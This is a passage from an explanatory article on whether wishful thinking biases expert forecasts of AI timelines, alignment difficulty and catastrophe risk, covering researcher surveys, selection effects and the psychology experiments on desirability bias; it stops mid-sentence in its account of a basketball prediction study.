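# Desirability bias and motivated reasoning in forecasts of AI outcomes

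## What it means for a wish to bias a forecast about AI

Desirability bias, commonly called wishful thinking, is the effect that wanting or not wanting an outcome has on how likely a person judges it to be. It is a form of motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach some conclusion shapes how a person looks for and weighs evidence. Psychologists have studied wishes and expectations since the 1930s, usually in elections, sport and games of chance.

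Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) attract the same suspicion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two well-known researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field adds that the online argument has begun to turn tribal, with name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Both insults imply a guess about motive, that the doomer has grown attached to the disaster or that the accelerationist believes in a safe future because it suits him. Testing such a guess requires specifying the forecast, the wish, and the error that the wish would cause.

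### Three forecasts

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching this level by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

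A change of wording can move these dates by decades without changing what anyone hopes for. The researchers gave 2098 as the 50% year for machines being able to take over every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same milestone. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who gave the probability of success by a fixed year put the 50% point 34 years off, while respondents who named the year for a fixed probability put it 17 years off.

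*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it will be to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. It has no standard unit, so surveys have to ask about it indirectly, through related statements. Field asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% did.

The *catastrophe estimate*, often called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Portfolio, researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%; the 2023 median was 5%. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so the 10% is not an estimate for extinction alone. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. The wording of the question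 seems to affect these estimates less than it affects timelines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares four versions of the question from 2023, and the median was 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. That difference is small compared with the differences between researchers.

The 2024 figures come from 1,580 researchers. About one in ten of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among them. Another weakness of such surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

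### The definition, and four things it excludes

Psychologists rely on a definition from Krizan and Windschitl's (2007) review of the experimental literature, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. It says that desirability bias occurs when the desirability of an outcome leads a person to expect it more, or its undesirability leads them to expect it less. The definition is causal, so measuring the bias means comparing forecasts by the same person, with the same evidence, that differ only in how much she wants the outcome. If she would say 40% while wanting it and 30% while indifferent, the bias is ten percentage points. Nobody can run the same person twice in this way, so Krizan and Windschitl insist on experiments that vary how much people want the outcome.

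They also distinguish outcome predictions from probability judgments. An outcome prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as which team will win or which card will come up. A probability judgment is an estimate of how likely something is, in numbers or words. A wish could affect one without affecting the other. For example, someone who gives exactly even odds on human-level AI by 2042 and then has to answer yes or no may well choose the answer she hopes is true, while her probability stays at 50%.

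Krizan and Windschitl treat desirability bias as a subtype of motivated reasoning, and they think the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for motivated reasoning as a whole. People rate a test as less valid after doing badly on it, and they find research less convincing when it bodes ill for them. They can rarely check such judgments against an outcome, but they can soon check a prediction about a card or a football match. Forecasters know this, so they have a reason to keep their wishes out of the prediction. Krizan and Windschitl call this a verifiability constraint. They were not writing about AI, but the constraint may be weaker for AI forecasts. Nobody can check a prediction about 2042 until then, and if a catastrophe proves a very low risk estimate wrong, few people may survive to correct it. Wishes may therefore influence AI forecasts more than they influence predictions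 about cards or football, but this is a conjecture that only experiments on AI forecasts can test.

Overoptimism is also distinct from desirability bias. A person is overoptimistic when she rates a good outcome as likelier than some objective standard warrants, and her wishes need not be the cause. Krizan and Windschitl mention people who underrate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it, and roulette players who misunderstand chance. Desirability bias can also occur without overoptimism. A researcher whose eagerness for advanced AI pulls her forecast from 2050 to 2040 shows desirability bias even if it arrives in 2040. No objective standard exists for estimates of AI catastrophe, so researchers cannot at present directly test whether those estimates are overoptimistic.

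People have a strong tendency to expect what they want, which is called the preference-expectation link. In the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that Roosevelt would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. The same pattern appears in American presidential elections from 1950 to 1982, and among football fans and professional investment managers. Krizan and Windschitl accept the link but deny that it proves a bias, since expectations can shape preferences and a third factor can shape both.

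The last exclusion covers outcomes that the forecaster can influence. Her wish belongs in such a forecast because it can change the result, as when a runner who badly wants to win trains harder. Krizan and Windschitl confine their review to outcomes that the forecaster cannot affect, but many AI forecasters can affect the outcomes they predict. When the head of a laboratory predicts that a system will be built within three years, the forecast is partly a plan, and wanting the system is a fair reason to expect it.

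### Which error each wish would cause

The direction of each bias follows from what people want. Someone eager for the benefits of AI wants it to come soon, and wants it to be easy to make safe because a dangerous system delivers no benefits. Someone afraid of AI wants it to come late or never. Almost nobody wants a catastrophe, though, and if AI does come, the frightened person wants it to be easy to make safe as much as the enthusiast does.

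| Forecaster | Wish | Error in the timeline | Error in alignment difficulty | Error in the catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager for AI's benefits | AI soon, and easy to make safe | Too short | Judged too easy | Too low |
| Afraid of AI | AI late or never, and easy to make safe if it comes | Too long | Judged too easy | Too low |

Some AI researchers fall into each row. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Researchers are also split almost evenly in their wishes about speed. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 34% would feel most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years, 34%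 with slower progress and 29% with the current pace. If desirability bias affects timeline forecasts, it may therefore spread researchers' answers apart and leave the middle of the range roughly where it was.

The last two columns differ because both camps want the same outcome. Desirability bias in the strict sense predicts that everyone's catastrophe estimate is too low. It doesn't easily explain why one person's estimate is 1% and another's is 25%, unless one of them wants survival more or is more easily swayed by what they want.

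### Turing's heads in the sand

The suspicion that wishes bias beliefs about AI is as old as the serious discussion of thinking machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) went through the objections to the claim that machines could think, and called one of them "Heads in the Sand". Its holders find the consequences "too dreadful" and conclude, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing did not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more fitting, and that perhaps people should seek it in the transmigration of souls.

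The objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful is worthless as an argument, since how dreadful a machine would be has no bearing on whether anyone can build it. But Turing took it quite seriously as an explanation of why people doubt that machines can think. He wrote that people seldom express the thought so openly, but that it affects most who consider the question, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He had no experimental evidence for any of this. He answered the mathematical and philosophical objections on their merits, whatever he thought of the motives behind them.

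A critic could have accused Turing of wishful thinking in return. In his imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play it well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. He designed computers and presumably liked the prospect.

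His doubters belong in the second row of the table because they dread the machine and so predict that it is far off. Some of the people most worried about AI today fit that row badly. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, reports that the head of a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. On that estimate, dangerous AI is near and fairly likely. Desirability bias would push someone afraid of AI toward a later date and a lower probability, so if it has affected this estimate, the estimate would be higher without it.

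If pessimists believe what they want to believe, they must want something other than the outcome they predict. One possible motive is caution. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 10% may say 20% because ignoring a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, though their belief stays the same. Another is status, since people whose careers depend on a warning gain when others take it seriously. A forecaster who has repeated a high figure for years may also find it embarrassing to lower it. Krizan and Windschitl mention the wish to avoid disappointment, which can make people less optimistic about an outcome they long for. Fear might also raise an estimate without any wish being involved.

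Most of these are motives to hold a belief, or to gain something by stating it, and have little to do with wanting the event itself. Optimists have such motives too. An engineer who builds AI systems wants to survive, like anyone else, but also wants the work to be defensible, and a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe makes it easier to defend. This wider kind of motivated reasoning could push optimists and pessimists apart, whereas desirability bias pushes both in the same direction. It is also much harder to establish, because a critic can find a self-serving motive for almost any forecast.

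### How researchers measure the connection

Studies of wishes and forecasts report their results in three main units.

The *odds ratio* suits yes-or-no answers. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, so 80% means odds of 4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. In 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, which gives odds of 93 to 7, or about 13. If the 27% of Hoover's supporters who did not predict Hoover all expected Roosevelt, their odds were 27 to 73, or 0.37. The odds ratio is then about 36. The ratio of the two percentages is only 3.4, so readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of percentages will overrate many findings.

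The *standardised mean difference* (*d*) suits ratings and probabilities. It is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter. A variant, *g*, shrinks the result slightly to correct for small samples. In Field's survey, experts rated their agreement with the statement about turning AIs off on a five-point scale. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. The standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.32, so the standardised difference is roughly 1.2. (A strict *d* would use the standard deviation within the two groups, which Field does not give for this comparison.) If the answers followed a bell curve, a random member of the first group would agree more strongly than a random member of the second about 80% of the time. At a *d* of 0.2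 the figure would be 56%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

The *correlation*, *r*, measures how closely two quantities that vary by degrees follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no such relationship. If every extra point of enthusiasm for AI went with a timeline exactly two years shorter, *r* would be −1. For American presidential elections between 1950 and 1982, Krizan and Windschitl cite correlations of 0.42 to 0.68 between the candidate people meant to vote for and the one they expected to win. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, here 18% to 46%. The correlation is the same whether the hope produced the expectation or the expectation produced the hope.

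## Why hopes and forecasts can agree without any bias

Academics who expect more from AI also tend to think better of it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed 119 academic AI experts short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each expert saw a random 15 of 71 statements and rated how likely each was to come true and how good or bad it would be if it did. The experts' average ratings of likelihood and value correlated at 0.39. Among 1,100 members of the German public who rated the same statements, the correlation was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by email, so the experts' correlation may not hold for AI researchers in general.

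Wishful thinking could produce the experts' correlation. Several other processes could produce it too, without anyone's wish distorting a forecast.

### Expectations that shape wishes

Whether people want a technology depends partly on what they think it will do. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and stay under control has good reason to want it soon, while someone who sees a one-in-four chance of catastrophe has good reason to want it delayed. This may explain the gap in Field's survey, where the experts who wanted artificial general intelligence soon (AGI, roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people) were much more likely to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. They may have wanted AGI soon partly because they already believed an off switch would work, so the gap doesn't show that eagerness made them complacent.

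People also come to like outcomes they expect. Just before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost, in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans. They varied how likely each candidate's victory seemed, then asked how desirable it would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if the candidate belonged to the other party. The effect appeared only when people cared about the event. Laurin, in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. San Franciscans emphasized the benefits of a ban on plastic water bottles, and did so more once it took effect.

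Neither study was about AI, but the same could happen to a translator who becomes convinced that machines will do her job by 2035. She may start to dwell on the advantages, and would then say in a survey that she both wants and expects AI. A motive has shaped her thinking, but this is not desirability bias because it changed her wish and not her forecast.

### Causes that shape both

A third factor can cause both the wish and the forecast. A student who reads an optimistic book about advanced AI may then both expect it sooner and want it more. Temperament could have the same effect, if cheerful people like new technology and also expect it to work.

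*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyses the same 1,100 Germans, includes one possible shared cause, "AI readiness", meaning how well people understand AI and feel able to use it. People who scored higher on it rated the AI statements as slightly more likely (*r* = 0.09) and somewhat more positive (*r* = 0.22). If a trait is the only thing connecting two ratings, the correlation between them equals the product of the trait's correlations with each. Here that is 0.09 × 0.22, or about 0.02, and the observed correlation was only 0.04. To produce the experts' 0.39, a single trait would need a correlation of about 0.63 with both ratings, and no trait in the German survey comes close. Several weaker causes could together produce a correlation that high, though, and people who chose the same profession may share many of them.

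Where researchers trained may affect both their hopes for AI and their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which those with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America. If place of training also affects how much people look forward to AI, their hopes and forecasts would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

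### Who enters the field

People choose their careers partly because of what they expect, and this can produce a large difference between groups even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing a career, and half of them expect advanced AI soon. Of those 500, 30% go into AI research, compared with 10% of the other 500.

| | Expect AI soon | Expect AI late | Share expecting it soon |
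|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the field | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Stay out | 350 | 450 | 44% |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% |

If half of a population expects AI soon, and 30% of that half enters the field compared with 10% of the other half, then three-quarters of the field will expect AI soon even though no one has changed their mind. The odds of expecting AI soon are 3 inside the field and 0.78 outside it, an odds ratio of about 3.9. Most people who work on AI presumably want it to succeed, so a survey comparing them with outsiders would show a strong link between wanting AI and expecting it soon. With equal starting groups, the 75% share depends only on the ratio of the two entry rates, so rates of 3% and 1% would produce a smaller field with the same share.

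The example leaves open who is right. But if the 1,000 forecasts scatter evenly around the true date, selection will make the field's average too early even though each member reasoned honestly. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* makes the same point about "unbiased but noisy forecasters".

AI Impacts looked for this effect in public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. AI Impacts sorted the people who had made predictions since 2000 into four groups. For each person, it used roughly the first year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

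| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The predictions behind the 2033 and 2051 figures span at least twelve years and come from a time when few researchers worked on AGI, so they don't show what researchers expect now. The relevant finding is the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and the rest of the AI field. Katja Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher did.

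AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection probably explains part of the gap. Optimists about AI are more likely to go into the field, and people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialise in it. The page estimates that the bias from selection is at most about as large as the gap, and that most of it is in the smaller group. Likewise, in the worked example, selection moves the field 25 points from the population's 50% and outsiders only 6 points.

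But AI Impacts also concedes that expertise could explain the gap. AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they know more about it, in which case outsiders should move their forecasts towards the researchers'. AI Impacts allows that expertise might instead make people expect AI later. That would hide part of the selection effect, which could then be larger than the gap, so the gap is not a firm upper limit.

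Grace considered a third explanation, the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. She then asked whether the shape of the predictions could distinguish the three explanations. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion, for instance by half. Selection would make the AGI researchers' forecasts look like the early end of the AI researchers' forecasts. Expertise might narrow the range of dates or rule some out. All three patterns roughly fitted the data, so she could not choose between the explanations, though she found it hard to imagine that selection contributed nothing.

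How dangerous people think AI is can also affect what they choose to work on and think about. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses a survey of people working in AI safety and governance, who were more worried on average than AI researchers in earlier surveys. People who already think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing one, so their high average is not evidence that the work inflates their estimates. A result from Grace and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Among researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 41% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome, compared with 68% of those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether thinking more about the subject made researchers gloomier or gloomier researchers chose to think more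 about it.

Selection can also hide a link between hopes and forecasts. Suppose some people join AI research because they expect results soon, and others because they love the subject. The researchers who do not love the subject will mostly be those who expect results soon, so they may seem more confident of quick results than the enthusiasts. A survey of only AI researchers could therefore miss a real desirability bias. Statisticians call this kind of distortion Berkson's paradox, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the choice of its 71 statements could have caused a similar one.

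### Who answers and who publishes

Surveys collect the views of people who agree to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran more than a decade ago. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a recent posting of their old report, describes how they pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether others who refused thought like him. Three answered, and all three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the average for their group, though one was later than the group's median. This is weak evidence against a large bias from non-response, because three people are few and a sceptic as firm as Dreyfus would probably have refused again.

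Later surveys have the same problem. Field thinks that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his survey. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 20% chance that a computer capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible or important. In both surveys, strong interest in a subject may go with strong expectations about it because of who took part.

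Publishing filters opinions more heavily than surveys do. AI Impacts gives several reasons why early dates are published more often than late ones. Writers like to say surprising things. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is also more concerned about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so is more likely to write about it. Record-keeping adds to the effect. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

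According to AI Impacts, surveys avoid much of this because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide to take part before they see the questions. By its very rough estimate, the median predicted date is less than a decade later in surveys than in public statements. That gap is smaller than the one between the two kinds of researcher, but it adds to a false impression. People who write books about AI also tend to have strong feelings about it. A reader who knows the debate only through books and interviews will therefore meet many people who expect AI soon and care intensely about it, and few who expect it late and hardly care.

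### Control and caution

Forecasters should take their wishes into account when they can act on them, and doing so can change a forecast substantially. Suppose the head of a laboratory gives a project a 50% chance of success within three years if the company commits to it fully, and 10% otherwise. If she is so eager that full commitment is 90% likely, her forecast should be 46%. If she were lukewarm and full commitment were only 30% likely, it should be 22%. Her eagerness legitimately adds 24 percentage points because it makes full commitment more likely.

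Her rivals can check this. A competitor who has the same evidence and knows how determined she is should also say 46%, whatever he hopes for. If he says 30%, her determination doesn't explain the 16-point gap. She may have better information, be underestimating the difficulties of her project, or be thinking wishfully. In January 2025, leaders of AI companies were giving about a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, though their definition of AGI was unclear, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The review credits them with the best view of the next generation of systems and the most accurate recent forecasts, but lists selection bias and incentives to hype among their weaknesses. Those weaknesses, their better information and their control over what their companies build could all push their forecasts in the same direction.

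Control over the outcome also matters for the forecasts of people who fear AI. A campaigner who thinks her movement will win a ban can reasonably expect AI to arrive later than a campaigner who thinks hers will lose.

Cautionary reporting, in which someone's stated forecast differs from their private one, can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Connor Leahy and Gabe say that many people in AI safety told them they would like progress towards AGI to stop but think this infeasible. According to the post, these people held back in public because they expected extreme claims to damage their credibility on the policies they thought achievable. Leahy and Gabe are criticizing this practice, and they do not measure how common it is. If it is common, some very worried people's public estimates are too low, and the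 link between fearing AI and predicting disaster is stronger in private forecasts than in public ones.

A published date can also differ from its authors' forecast for reasons unrelated to bias. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors. While they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid phase moved from 2027 to 2028. One of the co-authors explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year often comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team also accepted some loss of plausibility in exchange for detail. Anyone looking for the team's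 hopes or fears in the 2027 date would therefore be examining a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median.

### Isolating the effect of a wish

Many causal explanations can fit the correlation from a single survey. The experts' correlation of 0.39 between wishes and forecasts could arise because wishes raise forecasts, because forecasts raise wishes, or because a shared cause has a correlation of 0.63 with each. Surveying more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Questions about respondents' backgrounds help only with the shared causes that the researchers thought to ask about.

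An experiment can separate desirability bias from other reasons why hopes and forecasts agree. Researchers give everyone the same evidence about an outcome, then pick half the participants at random and give only them a reason to want it, such as a cash prize if a particular card comes up. Because the groups are random, earlier expectations, upbringing and choice of career cannot explain a difference between them. If nobody can influence which card comes up, control over the outcome cannot explain it either. Randomisation does not rule out cautionary reporting, because a prize might change what people say without changing what they believe. Paying for accurate answers reduces that problem.

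With AI, it is harder to vary people's hopes while holding their evidence fixed. Telling one group that AI will cure cancer makes AI more attractive, but it also implies that AI will be very capable, which is a fair reason to change a forecast. A few researchers have still run experiments that vary how desirable an AI future looks. Others have looked for a trait that affects people's hopes but has little to do with the evidence, such as age, since older people have more reason to hope that AI arrives soon.

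The other option is to follow the same people over time. Krizan and Windschitl think that measuring preferences and expectations on several occasions can help to separate cause from effect, but note that few researchers had done it. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares the answers of 49 researchers who answered the same version of a question about high-level machine intelligence in 2016 and 2019, and who gave later dates in 2019. The identical wording mattered because a change of wording can move such dates a long way. A panel designed to detect desirability bias would also record how much each person wanted AI in each round. Researchers could then check whether people who were keener in the first round had moved their forecasts earlier by the second, compared with others who started from the same forecast. This would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because keen people may follow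 different news, which could change their forecasts.

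## Laboratory tests of whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

Most of the strong evidence for desirability bias comes from experiments that give people a random reason to want a particular card. These experiments date back to the early 1950s.

### The marked-card experiment

Marks published the first version in 1951, with children. As Krizan and Windschitl describe the procedure, each child saw five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair held the same share of picture cards, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the pair. A picture card drawn from one pack won the child a point, and one drawn from the other lost a point. Marks told the children the shares and asked before each draw whether they expected a picture, meaning "what you really believe will happen". Far more children expected a picture when it would win a point than when it would lose one. The two packs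 in a pair gave identical evidence, so unbiased children would have expected a picture equally often from both. With 10% picture cards, almost half expected a picture from the winning pack and none expected one from the losing pack.

Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the decks, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points. The odds ratio was 1.7, compared with 15.9 for the children Marks tested.

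The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants had no reason to separate their expectations from their wishes. A child who says "picture" loses nothing by being wrong, so the answer may only express a hope. To address this, Crandall, Solomon and Kellaway stressed accuracy in their instructions, and they found the effect only in decks where half the cards were marked. Budescu and Bruderman paid small sums for accuracy in 1995 and also found a weaker effect at other proportions.

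Another worry was that participants, who usually picked the card themselves, may have felt that they could influence the draw. People are more hopeful about a coin toss when they toss the coin themselves. Budescu and Bruderman had the experimenter pick the card for some participants, and in two experiments this made no difference to the predictions.

A third flaw in the classic studies, which took longer to fix, was that the same experimenter announced what a marked card was worth and then asked for the prediction, so a tone of voice could have hinted at the expected answer. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, removed this possibility by showing each card's worth on a computer screen that only the participant could see and having the participant answer by clicking a button. Fifteen students predicted draws from 30 decks of ten cards, earning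 25 cents for each correct prediction. The bias appeared again, so the experimenter's behaviour cannot fully explain it.

### Pooling the experiments

Krizan and Windschitl looked for every experiment that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. They found 17 reports, 15 of them published, and pooled the results in three groups.

| Kind of event | What people gave | Samples | People | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
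|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Probability judgment | 9 | 286 | *g* = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Natural settings | Probability judgment | 5 | 409 | *g* = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

The first row excludes Marks's children because their result was much larger than any other. "Natural settings" covers contests and other events that are not pure chance, such as a game of darts.

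An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 50% of people name an outcome when they don't want it, about 69% will name it when they do. If the starting share is 20%, it rises to about 36%. The share could rise from 50% to 69% even if everyone still thinks the chance is 50%, because people can break the tie by naming the outcome they want.

The second row covers direct measures of stated likelihood, and the average effect is almost zero. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a *g* of 0.01 is a shift of 0.15 points, and the interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.8 points. People gave slightly lower probabilities to the outcomes they wanted in about half of the individual results. In one of the few studies with a positive result, people could win a hamburger by picking the right card out of ten, and hungry participants were more confident of winning than the others.

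This null result is limited because someone who knows that five of ten cards are marked can answer 50% without any judgment, whatever she hopes for. Real-world forecasters rarely have such a number to copy, so the third row is more relevant to them. With the same scatter of 15 points, a *g* of 0.20 is a shift of three points.

The five samples behind that figure gave different results. The largest effect came from the first of two experiments by Price, who put participants into arbitrary teams for a darts contest. Everyone threw one dart while the others watched, then judged how likely a randomly chosen member of each team was to land closer to the bull's-eye. People rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents rated them. In an experiment by Klein, participants won $15 if a particular person did better at estimating numbers of dots. They became overoptimistic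 about that person only if they had first heard that the person had won the opening round. Krizan and Windschitl's own study used a trivia contest and found no bias overall. Participants were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories such as fast food chains and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music.

The pooled calculation assumes that all five samples estimate a single true effect, which is hard to believe when the results range from −0.21 to 1.30. The interval of 0.08 to 0.31 is therefore probably too narrow. The average may also be too high, because two further experiments in natural settings found no significant bias but did not report enough detail to be included. This row supports at most a small positive effect.

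### Null results and false optimism

Bar-Hillel and Budescu called the wishful thinking effect "elusive". According to Krizan and Windschitl, Bar-Hillel and Budescu ran four experiments in which people judged the probability of drawing a certain colour from a display or a jar, with an award for the most accurate participant. Two experiments found no effect, and two found a weak effect in the opposite direction.

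Bar-Hillel and Budescu then tested events without a known probability. Participants who imagined holding shares in one of two firms bidding for a contract did not rate that firm's chances higher. In a similar scenario, participants did rate a result as more likely when it would earn them a ticket for a $75 lottery. Bar-Hillel and Budescu tried to repeat this with a real event, a move of at least 20 points in the Dow Jones share index within a week, and found no bias. However, they had promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments led them to suspect that this prize had suppressed the bias.

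People who believe in a general human optimism usually have different evidence in mind, namely that most people think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. In the usual test, participants rate their own risk of an event such as heart disease from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks must average out to the average risk, so researchers have read a negative group average as a bias. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain why an unbiased group can produce one. Take lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the United Kingdom get, and suppose that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that their risk is below average and circle −1. The group average is then

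0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. To balance the answers, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3.

The same arithmetic can make people look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will not experience them and can truthfully rate their chances as below average. A real motivational bias would produce optimism about both good and bad events, so the two explanations can be tested against each other. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for these statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the probability of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, a finding that belongs with the evidence on dread.

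Krizan and Windschitl had already excluded such comparisons from their review because the studies do not vary how much anyone wants the outcome. Harris and colleagues' criticism therefore does not apply to the card experiments. It does remove one common reason for assuming that an optimistic AI forecast must reflect a general human tendency toward optimism.

### Why predictions move when probabilities don't

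Windschitl and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a participant's wishes could lead her to predict a wanted card from a deck with four cards she wants and six she doesn't. Her wishes could make "four out of ten" seem like more than it is, which they call biased evaluation. They could lower the probability she requires before predicting a card, so that 40% is enough for a card she wants but not for one she doesn't. Or she could see her answer as a guess and guess the outcome she wants. Only the first would change how likely she thinks a wanted card is.

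Windschitl and colleagues favour the third, which they call the biased-guessing account. It fits the pooled results well. A prediction about a shuffled deck is largely arbitrary, and the bias was largest in decks with half the cards marked, where the prediction is completely arbitrary. The pooled odds ratio for those decks was 4.26, compared with 2.55 for decks with 10% marked, although the differences between proportions were not statistically significant. Questions about probability involve less guessing, and the bias disappears when people are asked them. In another of their experiments, people chose between two answers to trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes a louder noise, and had a financial reason to want one answer to be true. They showed no bias overall, but they did on questions so hard that they could see no difference in the evidence for the two answers.

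Participants in these experiments also lose very little money by predicting the outcome they want. In the 2010 card study, when a deck has four wanted cards and six others, predicting a wanted card reduces the chance of being right from 60% to 40%. A correct prediction earns 25 cents, so the average loss is five cents, and there is no loss when the deck has five of each.

The card experiments all gave people the odds. *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, by Park, Windschitl and colleagues, used sporting contests instead. In one study, 269 students watched about six minutes of a women's college basketball game. A coin flip assigned each student to the red or the white team, and they would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and was one point behind. Half of the students were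 asked which team would win, and the other half which team was more likely to win. Both questions had the same two possible answers, and logically a person should give the same answer to each.

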